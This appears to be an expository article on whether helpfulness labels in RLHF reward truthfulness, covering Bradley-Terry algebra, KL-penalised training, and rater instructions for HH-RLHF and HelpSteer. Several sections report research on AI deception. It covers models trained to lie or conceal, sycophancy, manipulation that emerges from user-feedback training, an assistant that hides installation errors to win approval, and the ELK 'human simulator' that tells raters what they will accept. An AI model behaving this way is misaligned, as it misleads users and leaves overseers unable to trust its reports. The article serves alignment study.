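# How helpfulness labels reward truthfulness in language model training

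## What helpfulness labels are, and the question about truth

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on human judgements of their answers. One common kind is the helpfulness label, for which a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the more helpful one. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One answer names Canberra and adds that the federal parliament has met there since 1927. The other names Sydney and makes the same claim about the parliament. Both answers are two sentences long, clearly written and equally friendly. The rater has to choose the more helpful one, and nothing on the screen mentions truth. A rater who doesn't know the capital would have to guess, but one who does will probably pick Canberra, so truth may well decide that rater's choice.

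### From a choice to a trained assistant

A preference comparison is the record of one such choice. It contains the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater chose, but not the reason. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected these records. Raters chatted with a language model about whatever they liked, asking for advice, edits to a document or help with a task. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies, chose one and continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Raters could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest mark and counted all the others equally, so each remaining label is a single bit. Over three rounds, they collected roughly 118,000 comparisons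 for helpfulness.

Raters are far too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model on the raters' comparisons to score answers in their place. This preference model, which many papers call a reward model, takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts these scores until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, and the gap between two scores predicts how often raters would choose the higher-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues found these predictions very accurate for preference models trained only on helpfulness data.

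The score therefore predicts which answer people will choose. If raters pick the Canberra answer over the Sydney answer seven times in ten, a well-fitted preference model will score it higher by the gap that corresponds to that rate. If raters mostly go by tone, the score will follow tone, because the procedure doesn't check answers against any factual source.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, and the preference model scores them in place of the raters. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bai and colleagues later repeated the whole process in a loop, having raters compare answers from the newly trained models and updating the preference models with these comparisons about once a week. Even then, whatever importance the raters gave to truth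 affected the assistant only through the preference model's scores.

Developers still collect judgements like these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do for the company. But helpfulness is now rarely the whole training signal. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* lists correctness, style, helpfulness, compliance and safety among the things on which the company judges an assistant's main answers. Because correctness is judged separately, an observer who sees that a finished product gets its facts right can infer very little about what the helpfulness labels contributed.

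### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness means saying things that are true, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty means saying what one believes and not trying to mislead. The two usually go together, so people use the words interchangeably, but a speaker can easily have one without the other.

Suppose a model has learned from careless travel writing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and gives this answer however the question is worded. Its answer is false but honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) use almost the same case in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, where a model that consistently names Toronto as the capital of France is making an error, which they do not count as a lie. A model can also mislead by saying something true. Suppose a user asks whether Canberra is bigger than Sydney, and the model replies that Canberra is Australia's largest inland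 city. That is true, but Sydney has more than ten times as many people, and if the model chose its reply to hide this, it has misled the user.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a lie. Wang and Treutlein's group define it as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. By that definition the inland-city reply is not a lie, but a model that gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one has lied, even though it deceived nobody. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, gave the AI system that sorted their examples a longer list of lies, which includes "technically true but misleading information". Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, also define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, but they require the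 model to know this in the context where it makes the statement. A model that is confused in one conversation but would get the answer right in another has lied by Wang and Treutlein's definition but not by this one.

Confusing truth with honesty also causes problems in practice. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, which announces a test called MASK with more than 1,000 scenarios, argues that developers often report their models becoming more "truthful" based on a measure that mixes honesty with accuracy. When the test separates the two, larger models are more accurate but not necessarily more honest.

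A rater sees only the text of two answers and has no way to find out what a model believes. Hopkins and colleagues first asked each question neutrally and recorded the answer, then asked again under pressure (such as a threat or a role to play) and looked for a contradiction. They then gave the candidates to another model, GPT-5, together with the correct answers, and about a quarter of the labels changed at that stage. Even with all the evidence, it is hard to tell a lie from confusion. Cooney and colleagues looked instead at the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. One of the models they trained for the purpose reasons that it knows the user is female, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender. A person who saw only the reply would find nothing wrong with it.

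An honest mistake and a deliberate lie in the same words therefore earn the same label. The text can sometimes give evidence of honesty or dishonesty, since a long conversation can expose a contradiction and a reply can admit uncertainty. But admitting uncertainty may not be rewarded. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on two answers about American presidential elections. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search, while the other gave a confident, well-organised account with the wrong number of electors. The preference models strongly favoured the second. This is weak evidence about ordinary answers, because people wrote both answers by hand and the preference models were trained only on text that models wrote, but it does show how an honest reply can look less useful than an incorrect one.

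### Two meanings of "helpful-only"

The term "helpful-only" often comes up when people ask what helpfulness training does by itself. It has two meanings, and people arguing about honesty tend to shift from one to the other.

"Helpful-only" sometimes describes data. Bai and colleagues collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, in which raters tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. The helpfulness set by itself is helpful-only data. An assistant trained on it alone was far easier to talk into harmful behaviour than one trained on both sets.

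"Helpful-only" now more often describes a model that complies with every request. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) defines helpful-only models as models without safety training that never refuse a user, and reports that leading AI companies use them internally for red teaming, the deliberate search for bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence operation on its own. The finished model refuses such tasks, so Anthropic tested a helpful-only version, which it describes as having no safeguards.

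*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed safety-related questions and refusals from its later training data, then trained it against a reward model to answer every query. Helpful-only models are meant never to refuse, but OpenAI's helpful-only version of another model, o3-mini, still refused in some subject areas.

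So a helpful-only model need not have learned from helpful-only data, and a model that did may still refuse some requests. In both uses, "only" excludes harmlessness but not honesty. Bai and colleagues wanted assistants that were helpful, honest and harmless, but they built datasets only for helpfulness and harmlessness, partly because they thought methods other than human feedback might teach honesty better. The recipe for GPT-4o removes refusals, but nothing in it would undo any earlier training that taught the model to get its facts right or correct a user's mistake. There is therefore little reason to assume that a helpful-only model was never trained towards honesty.

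### Why anyone would want a model without honesty training

The best reason to want such a model is to test lie detectors, which are tools that examine a model's replies, written reasoning or internal activity and flag the statements it believes to be false. These tests need real lies, which are surprisingly hard to obtain.

Researchers can tell a model to lie, but a model playing a part may hold the beliefs that go with it for the length of the conversation. They can also train a model to lie, but Cooney and colleagues pointed out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have acquired something like a reflex, with no belief involved. Cooney and colleagues also examined seven families of publicly available models that were supposedly hiding something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying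 about. A detector that does not flag such a model may be working correctly.

They then trained 13 models of their own and used each model's written reasoning to check what it believed. The detectors that rely on internal activity or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50–0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies. Guessing would give 0.5.

Casademunt and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern, that dishonesty in models specially trained to lie may not resemble dishonesty that occurs naturally. They therefore studied models from Chinese developers, which are freely available and have been trained to censor political topics. The Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information.

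In all of these cases, somebody pushed the model towards falsehood. It would help to have a model that nobody had pushed in either direction, because any lies it told would not be by anyone's design. Such a model would also be a useful baseline for measuring what honesty training adds. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic raised the average honesty rate of their test models from 27% to 52% by training them on examples of honest behaviour, but they did not start from such a baseline. Their starting models were either Claude models that had already gone through Anthropic's normal training, which includes similar practices, or versions of Claude with extra training to lie or conceal.

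To train a language model for helpfulness without rewarding truthfulness, one could try taking a model that has only learned to predict text and applying RLHF with helpfulness labels but no honesty labels. This works only if the helpfulness labels don't themselves reward truthfulness.

### The question, stated precisely

The Canberra and Sydney answers differ only in truth, so they can help show whether training on helpfulness labels alone would leave a model indifferent to truth. If the labels didn't depend on truth, raters would choose each answer about equally often over many such choices, and the same would hold for every other kind of question. If raters choose Canberra more often, the labels reward truth, and the preference model could learn to reward it too and pass that preference on to the model it helps train.

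This question concerns the labels' own effect on truthfulness. A model that has read a large part of the internet already names Canberra most of the time, and might well continue to under labels that ignored truth completely, so a truthful assistant does not prove that the labels made it truthful. Indifference to truth also differs from a preference for falsehood. If raters reliably preferred the Sydney answer, perhaps because the user had said that Sydney was the capital and they liked to see the user agreed with, the labels would train the model toward a false answer. Because raters cannot see what a model believes, the question is directly about truthfulness and only indirectly about honesty.

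Truth can affect a helpfulness label in three ways. The most direct is that the instructions ask raters to consider it. Bai and colleagues told their raters to choose the more "helpful and honest" response, so their helpfulness label is partly an honesty label by design. A developer could remove this influence by rewriting the instructions.

A correct answer usually serves the rater better, and rewriting the raters' instructions would not change that. Someone who wants to see the Australian parliament and is told it is in Sydney may book a hotel about three hours' drive away from it. For a question like that, being helpful is mostly a matter of being right, so even a rater whose training never mentioned honesty will mark the wrong answer down. Correctness matters less for a request like a birthday poem for an aunt, which contains very little that could be wrong.

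Raters also dislike being misled, and this can affect their choice even when nothing practical depends on the answer. Someone who asked about the capital out of curiosity may still be annoyed by the Sydney answer. They may be more annoyed by the reply about the largest inland city once they notice that it dodges the question, even though every word of it is true. This is the only way that something close to honesty, and not just accuracy, could earn a reward without anyone asking for it.

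All three depend on the rater being able to tell which answer is true. A rater who has never heard of Canberra and doesn't look it up gives the true answer no advantage, whatever the instructions are.

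## Theory: when a choice of the more helpful answer rewards truth

Raters miss many falsehoods. How strongly their labels reward truth, if at all, depends on how often they notice a false claim and which answer they tend to prefer when they don't. Simple algebra shows how these two factors combine and how strongly training then magnifies the result.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

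P(A preferred to B) = s(rA − rB)

where rA and rB are the scores of the two answers and s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the formula to train simulated robots and Atari players from human choices, and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

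Only differences count. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The formula also works backwards. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, a preference model with enough data and enough flexibility will learn the gap

rA − rB = ln(p/(1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. A 60% share gives a gap of about 0.41.

A single comparison makes it hard to tell how much truth contributed to the choice. In an example Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, someone asks who the South African president is. The rejected answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The preferred answer is correct, but it is also longer and more careful, and the rater may have preferred it for any of these reasons. Isolating the effect of truth requires two answers that differ only in whether they are true, like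 the Canberra and Sydney answers.

### A rater who sometimes notices

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it comes from no published paper. Take two answers that differ only in one claim, which is true in the first and false in the second. With probability d, the rater notices the falsehood and favours the true answer by D points of score. Otherwise the rater doesn't notice, and the false answer looks better by g points. The true answer then wins with probability

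p = d × s(D) + (1 − d) × s(−g)

A false claim can look better than a true one even when everything else is equal. Sydney sounds right as Australia's capital to many people who have never looked it up, and a made-up figure can be rounder or more welcome than the real one. Bai and colleagues found that their raters often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A reply with a link looks better sourced, and only a rater who clicks on the link will find out that the reply isn't.

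Suppose raters notice 30% of falsehoods (d = 0.3) and strongly prefer the true answer when they do (D = 3, so they pick it 95% of the time). When they miss the falsehood, they slightly prefer the false answer (g = 0.2, so they pick it 55% of the time). The probability that they pick the true answer is then p = 0.3 × 0.953 + 0.7 × 0.450, or about 0.60, and the learned gap is +0.41. The labels reward truth even though raters miss 70% of falsehoods, because their preference for the true answer when they notice is much stronger than their preference for the false one when they don't.

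If g rises to 1, raters who miss the falsehood pick the false answer 73% of the time. Then p is about 0.47 and the gap is −0.10, so the labels reward falsehood even though the raters notice just as many falsehoods as before.

Setting p to one half and solving for d gives the detection rate at which the labels are neutral:

d = (0.5 − s(−g)) / (s(D) − s(−g))

This break-even rate is about 0.10 when g is 0.2 and about 0.34 when g is 1. The table adds two other values of g. It uses d = 0.3 and D = 3 except in the last column, which shows the d needed to break even.

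| g | Raters who miss the falsehood and pick the false answer | Share won by the true answer (p) | Learned gap | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | +0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.55 | +0.20 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.47 | −0.10 | 0.34 |

The first row has precedents. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one option is obviously better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a version that estimates this chance from the data. Both treat errors as random choices between the two answers, which is what g = 0 means here. Random errors shrink the reward for truth but can't reverse it, so truth comes out ahead if raters ever detect the false answer. The gap can be negative only if raters lean towards the false answer.

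### Why strong feelings about lies don't help much

In the last row of the table, raters prefer the true answer by 3 points three times in ten and the false answer by 1 point seven times in ten. This averages to +0.2 in favour of the true answer, but the preference model learns −0.10, which favours the false one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why this happens. They call anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't given to the preference model "hidden context". Whether the rater noticed a falsehood is one example. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the average share of comparisons they win. Each choice counts as one vote, however strongly the rater feels about it. Fitting to numerical ratings by least squares would instead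 recover the average rating, and so would reward truth in this case.

Even if D were infinite, so that raters never chose an answer they noticed was false, the true answer would win only 49% of the time with g = 1 and d = 0.3. Making these raters harsher on the falsehoods they notice therefore could not tip the labels towards truth, but getting them to notice slightly more falsehoods would.

### What training does with the gap

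When developers train the language model on the score, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without this penalty, the best possible model would give only the top-scoring answer, or a few answers tied for the top. The penalty is a strength b multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the new model's answers.

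When there are only two possible answers, the optimum takes a few lines to find. Let q0 be the starting model's chance of giving the true answer and q the trained model's chance. Counting the false answer's score as zero, training maximises

q × gap − b × [q ln(q/q0) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q0))]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = q0/(1 − q0) × e^(gap/b)

Training therefore multiplies the starting model's odds of a true over a false answer by e^(gap/b). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the general result for any number of answers, in which the optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/b) and then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaling cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's, so the two-answer result holds however many other answers the model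 could give. It also holds for their method, which has the same optimum but trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate preference model.

With b = 0.2, the gap of +0.41 multiplies the odds of a true answer by about 7.7, and the gap of −0.10 multiplies them by about 0.6. A model that initially gives the true answer 80% of the time would end up giving it 97% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second.

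These are big changes for labels that split 60–40 and 47–53. Because the gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, e^(gap/b) equals those odds raised to the power 1/b, which here is the fifth power. If raters choose the true answer at odds of 1.5 to 1, the factor is about 7.6. A weaker penalty means a higher power. Bai and colleagues set their penalty at 0.001 and suspected that it might be unnecessary. With that value, the optimum would contain almost nothing but the answer that most raters favour, however slim the majority. Actual training runs stop far short of such an optimum, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many practical algorithms only approximate the objective. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change in training than to its size.

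The closest published theory concerns sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use raters' choices between answers that agree with a user's false belief and answers that correct it to derive whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic. They also show that training hardly changes a model that starts out confident in its knowledge. By the formula above, a factor of 0.6 lowers a model's share of true answers from 50% to 37%, but only from 99% to about 98%.

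They checked the direction of the effect on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public preference models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so correcting answers scored at least as well on most questions, despite the user's belief. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. This supports the prediction about direction, but picking the best of several samples differs from training, and the experiment doesn't test the size of the effect.

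### Labels that ignore truth

If raters choose the true and the false answer equally often, the gap is zero. Since e^0 is 1, training leaves the odds unchanged, whatever the strength of the penalty. A model that names Canberra nine times for every time it names Sydney would keep that ratio, so such labels don't make it less truthful.

Korbak and colleagues treat the starting model as a set of prior beliefs and the score as evidence, so that training updates those beliefs on the evidence. A gap of zero is like evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well and so gives no reason to change one's mind about either.

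Truth-indifferent labels preserve a model's odds of giving a true answer over a false one, even when those odds are poor. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe, which a developer would not want a model to assert in half of its answers. If a model had learned to do this in pretraining, truth-indifferent labels would not correct it. They would also leave the model just as able to continue a dishonest salesman's pitch. The odds they preserve are those of the model that RLHF starts from. Developers often start with a model that has already learned from examples of good answers, in which case the labels preserve whatever truthfulness the examples taught. They preserve the odds learned in pretraining only if RLHF starts from the pretrained model.

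The argument also depends on the penalty. Without it, any mix of two answers with the same score is equally good, and accidents of training could shift the balance between them.

A zero truth weight means that truth makes no difference to raters between answers whose other features are the same. A model's true and false answers often differ in other ways, so training can still change the share that are true. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are true, but the false ones are more often confident: 20% of all answers are true and confident, 40% true and hedged, 30% false and confident, and 10% false and hedged. Raters ignore truth and give confidence an advantage of 0.4. With b = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer over a hedged one by about 7.4. The ratio of true to false answers stays at two to three among confident answers and four to one among hedged ones. But most answers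 are now confident, so the share of true answers falls from 60% to about 45%, even though the labels contain no preference for falsehood.

### Where the assumptions fail

This all assumes that the preference model can distinguish true claims from false ones. Developers often build it from the language model they are about to train, so it probably has many of the same gaps in knowledge. If it can't identify Australia's capital, it can't consistently score Canberra above Sydney, even if every rater picked Canberra. The score then doesn't reward truth even though the labels do, and the odds of a true answer stay roughly the same. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text. If those features include precise dates but not truth, and true answers in the data tend to contain precise dates, the score may reward precise dates instead.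 The trained model could then raise its score by inventing dates.

Detection also varies by subject. Suppose raters catch 90% of false claims about geography and 10% of those about drug interactions, with D = 3 and g = 1 for both. The true answer then wins 88% of the geography comparisons but only 34% of those about drugs. If the data contain equal numbers of each, it wins 61% overall, and someone who looked only at that total would miss that the labels favor false answers about drugs. The preference model's input includes the question as well as the answer, so it can learn a different gap for each subject. With b = 0.2, the gap for drugs would cut the odds of a true answer to about 1/29 of their original value.

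Even within one subject, d changes during training, because training removes the errors that raters catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, makes an obvious error 30% of the time and makes a subtle one 10% of the time. Raters notice the obvious error nine times in ten and never notice the subtle one. An error they miss looks slightly better to them than the truth (g = 0.2). At the optimum with b = 0.2, the obvious error practically disappears, correct answers rise to 69%, and the subtle error rises to 31%. The model becomes more accurate, but its raters miss nearly all of its remaining errors. More comparisons from the same raters wouldn't correct this, because they prefer the subtle error to the correct answer.

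Training can reward manipulation and deception without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to use manipulative tactics. They studied this with simulated users. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze a case where an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A person who sees no errors may assume the installation went well, and if they reward the assistant for that, it learns to hide errors.

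### Two rules that fit the same labels

A language model could earn high scores by following either the rule "say what is true" or the rule "say what the rater will accept". Both rules lead to the same answer whenever the rater judges correctly, so the label rewards both. When the rater is wrong, the label rewards only the second rule. If raters judge truth correctly in 95 comparisons out of 100, the first rule fits 95 of the labels and the second fits all 100.

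The Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is about a general form of this problem, the difficulty of mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* distinguishes "direct translation", which reports what the AI's own model contains, from a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the same observations. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the example of a diamond watched by a camera. The diamond is safe in one world, while in another someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds because a person would see the same thing.

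Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that removing the raters' mistakes from the data only makes the labels reward telling the truth as much as telling people what they believe. Which of these two rules the model learns then depends on something other than the labels, perhaps on which is easier to learn.

To predict what raters accept, a preference model has to learn their blind spots in each subject. With few examples of those blind spots, it might sometimes learn the simpler rule of favouring true claims instead. More data and a more capable preference model would make this less likely. Lang and colleagues prove that when people see only part of what an AI does, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the behaviour that looks best to the person judging it. Compared with the behaviour that would truly be best, this behaviour makes the AI's performance look better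 than it is, spends effort on making a good impression, or does both.

To find out which rule a model has learned, researchers have to test it on questions that its raters get wrong, and someone else has to know the answers.

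## What raters were told in the public helpfulness datasets

Raters are more likely to notice a falsehood if they are looking for one, and how hard they look depends partly on what developers ask of them. Bai and colleagues printed long extracts from the instructions behind their dataset, HH-RLHF (short for helpful and harmless RLHF), which researchers still train on. Anthropic gave the raters a good deal of advice about truth, even for the half of the dataset that covers helpfulness.

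### Three rounds of comparisons

The helpfulness half has three parts, which differ mainly in the model that wrote the replies. For the first part, about 44,000 comparisons, raters talked to a language model with 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues had already adjusted it by context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had just read a set of example conversations, in this case with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. So even the earliest comparisons were between replies from a model that its developers had nudged towards honesty.

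The second part is the largest, with about 52,000 comparisons. The same model wrote several candidate replies to each message, usually 16, and a preference model trained on the first part chose high-scoring ones for raters to compare, a method called rejection sampling. The third part has about 22,000 comparisons, collected over about five weeks in a weekly cycle of RLHF and new comparisons, often with several models side by side.

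In the second and third parts, earlier raters' choices had therefore shaped the replies, which may have left fewer falsehoods that were easy to catch. Bai and colleagues didn't measure this, but they found that choosing between replies got harder as the conversations became more sophisticated.

In the last round, some raters could rewrite a reply, and the team recorded the rewrite as preferred to the original. A rater who corrected one wrong date would have produced a pair of replies that differ only in accuracy, like the Canberra and Sydney answers. Rewrites make up less than a tenth of the third part, and the researchers don't report how many corrected a fact.

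Most of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest from freelancers on Upwork. At one stage, about 20 people were producing roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept those who wrote well and varied their topics, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They didn't select anyone for the accuracy of their choices. About 30 "select" workers then received the high-priority tasks, so the habits of a few dozen people may largely determine how much the labels reward truthfulness.

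### What Anthropic asked for

When raters first opened the interface, they saw a pop-up window with short instructions and a link to a longer page. On that page, Anthropic said that choosing the more helpful and honest reply was the most important part of the job. It asked raters to consider whether a reply was an honest and reasonable attempt to help, such as a friend or an expert might make. Anthropic also told raters that "lying isn't helpful". It listed made-up facts, websites and statistics as the most common faults, asked raters to check specific claims even if they seemed believable, and warned them to be very careful not to reward a falsehood.

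Anthropic also warned raters not to reward false claims the assistant made about its own abilities. The models sometimes wrote as though they could look something up or ask a colleague, but they could do neither. Such a claim may not harm the user, so a rater who thought only about usefulness would have had little reason to mark it down.

Short descriptions of the dataset can leave out these details. Even Bai and colleagues, in their short description of its two halves, write only that raters chose the "more helpful" reply. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), which uses HH-RLHF to train an assistant, describes the helpfulness half in much the same way and doesn't mention honesty. Someone who knew the data only from a summary like this could reasonably think that raters for the helpfulness half were given no instructions about honesty.

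### Flight prices and a new dog

Two worked examples on the longer page show how Anthropic expected raters to apply its advice. In one, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. In the first reply, the assistant quotes $317 for a flight on October 8. Anthropic calls this terrible and tells raters never to reward it, since the assistant had no way of knowing the price or even the current date. In the second, which Anthropic calls great, the assistant says it has no internet access, recommends a search engine, and guesses that tickets cost a few hundred dollars. In the third, the assistant says in a single sentence that it can't search the internet and so can't help. Anthropic calls this good, but less helpful than the second.

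An honest reply that gives the user almost nothing therefore ranks above a specific answer that the assistant invented. Raters who judged by apparent usefulness might well have reversed that order, because $317 looks like exactly what the user asked for.

The reply that Anthropic calls great also contains a mistake. It bases its estimate on a distance of roughly 2,000 miles, but Dallas and Atlanta are only a little over 700 miles apart. The mistake hardly matters to the user, since the estimate is reasonable and the advice to use a search engine is sound. But Anthropic warned about false claims and apparently missed one in its own example, which suggests that a paid rater in a hurry might miss many.

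In the other example, a user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. Anthropic comments on five replies. One compliments the pets and asks for a fuller description, which is friendly but doesn't help. Another offers a link to a website, and Anthropic warns that the assistant can't access the internet and very often makes up websites. A third cites a made-up figure of 70% of pet owners and recommends feeding the animals next to each other at every meal. Anthropic calls this advice incorrect and overconfident.

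The remaining two replies both recommend introducing the animals slowly and in a controlled way. One adds that each animal needs a safe space and that a vet or trainer can help with serious problems. The other attributes the advice to the assistant's son Cody, whom it calls an expert on the three cats and two dogs at the family farm. Anthropic approves of the first and calls the second misleading and dishonest. A user who followed either reply would do roughly the same thing, so usefulness can't explain much of the difference between these verdicts, and Anthropic was asking raters to penalise the lie itself.

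### How far raters followed the advice

It is hard to know how many raters read the longer page or remembered it. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters use their own intuitions about helpfulness, hoping that many varied judgements would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked set. They didn't expect raters to do much fact-checking, even though the longer page asked for it. Pay may also have discouraged fact-checking, because Mechanical Turk workers were paid per task and every minute they spent checking a claim lowered their hourly rate.

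The clearest sign that raters didn't check much is that they often preferred replies with dead links, even though Anthropic had told them to distrust links. Bai and colleagues consider a dead link probably one of the simplest lies to debunk. Raters may have preferred these replies for other reasons, such as length or detail. The researchers didn't control for such features or report how often replies with dead links won. Even so, a falsehood this easy to detect often didn't stop a reply from winning.

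Raters' choices also differed from the researchers' more generally. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the raters picked the same reply about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it was trained to predict the raters' choices. The researchers suspected that this was a poor sample, and many of the disagreements could have been about tone or length rather than truth.

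Labelling projects usually catch careless raters by comparing some of their labels with a small set made carefully by researchers. Bai and colleagues found this hard with open-ended conversations, where the topic, the quality of the rater's writing and the model all vary. They had raters review each other's conversations, but the reviews were a poor guide to quality. A rater who wrote interesting conversations but ignored the advice about honesty could therefore have gone unnoticed.

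The researchers thought the instructions probably explained why their models became somewhat more honest. They didn't collect a second set of labels under instructions that left out honesty, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Truth in the harmlessness half

Leaving out the harmlessness comparisons also removes some labels about truth. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its select workers a Slack message with ideas for more advanced conversations. Under harmlessness, Anthropic suggested asking the assistant for important information and treating factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. It also suggested asking nonsense questions, such as why a cook should put machine screws in pasta, because it wanted the model to learn to contradict the user in such cases.

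Raters in this half chose the more harmful reply, and training for harmlessness rewards the reply they didn't choose. If a rater picked a confidently false answer as more harmful, training would reward the other answer, so these comparisons can reward truthfulness as the helpfulness comparisons do.

The message may have affected only a small share of the harmlessness comparisons. Roughly 42,000 of the 44,000 date from the first round, with the original model, and some of these may be older than the message. A second, larger group of workers, who mainly did harmlessness tasks, wasn't part of Anthropic's daily Slack conversations with the select workers. For the helpfulness half, the message also suggested asking the assistant who it was or whether it had a family, and encouraging it to admit to being an AI.

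### A separate scale for correctness

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), at the chip maker NVIDIA, objected in *HelpSteer* that existing helpfulness datasets didn't specify what made one response more helpful than another. They had about 200 contractors in the United States score 37,000 responses individually, from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Before starting, the contractors took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses.

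The guidelines define helpfulness as how useful and helpful the response is overall. A response scores 4 if it completely fits the spirit of the request and 0 if it misses the essence of what the user wanted. None of the five levels mentions facts, because correctness has its own scale. The lowest rating on that scale is for responses that are completely wrong or made up, and the highest is for responses that are completely accurate and leave out nothing necessary.

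Although NVIDIA used separate scales for helpfulness and correctness, contractors very likely still considered truth when scoring helpfulness, since the same contractor scored the same response on both scales. HelpSteer also treats correctness as part of helpfulness, proposing it as one of four attributes for assessing how helpful a response is.

Correctness scores reflect both truth and how much of the task a response completes, so a low score can mean that an answer was true but incomplete. In an example from the guidelines, a user supplies a paragraph about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary. One response copies only the paragraph's first sentence, that blue light is a wavelength naturally present in light, including sunlight. Nothing in the response is false, but it scores only 1 out of 4 for correctness because it doesn't complete the task.

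Wang, Dong and colleagues kept almost the same helpfulness and correctness scales for a successor dataset, *HelpSteer2*, but hired about 1,000 raters and had at least three score each response. They and their contractor eventually threw out about half of the annotations. Raters could also mark how sure they were about correctness, with an option for responses whose key claims they couldn't verify.

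Two examples in these guidelines show how the scales relate. In the first, a user gives a short text about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" scores 4 for both correctness and helpfulness. A full sentence with the same content also scores 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, so helpfulness can vary while correctness stays the same. In the second, a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One response blames the condition on a possibly tainted body and soul and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. It scores 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness. It also ignores the requested list format, which would have lowered its score anyway, but a rater who studied this example would be unlikely to conclude that a false answer could be very helpful.

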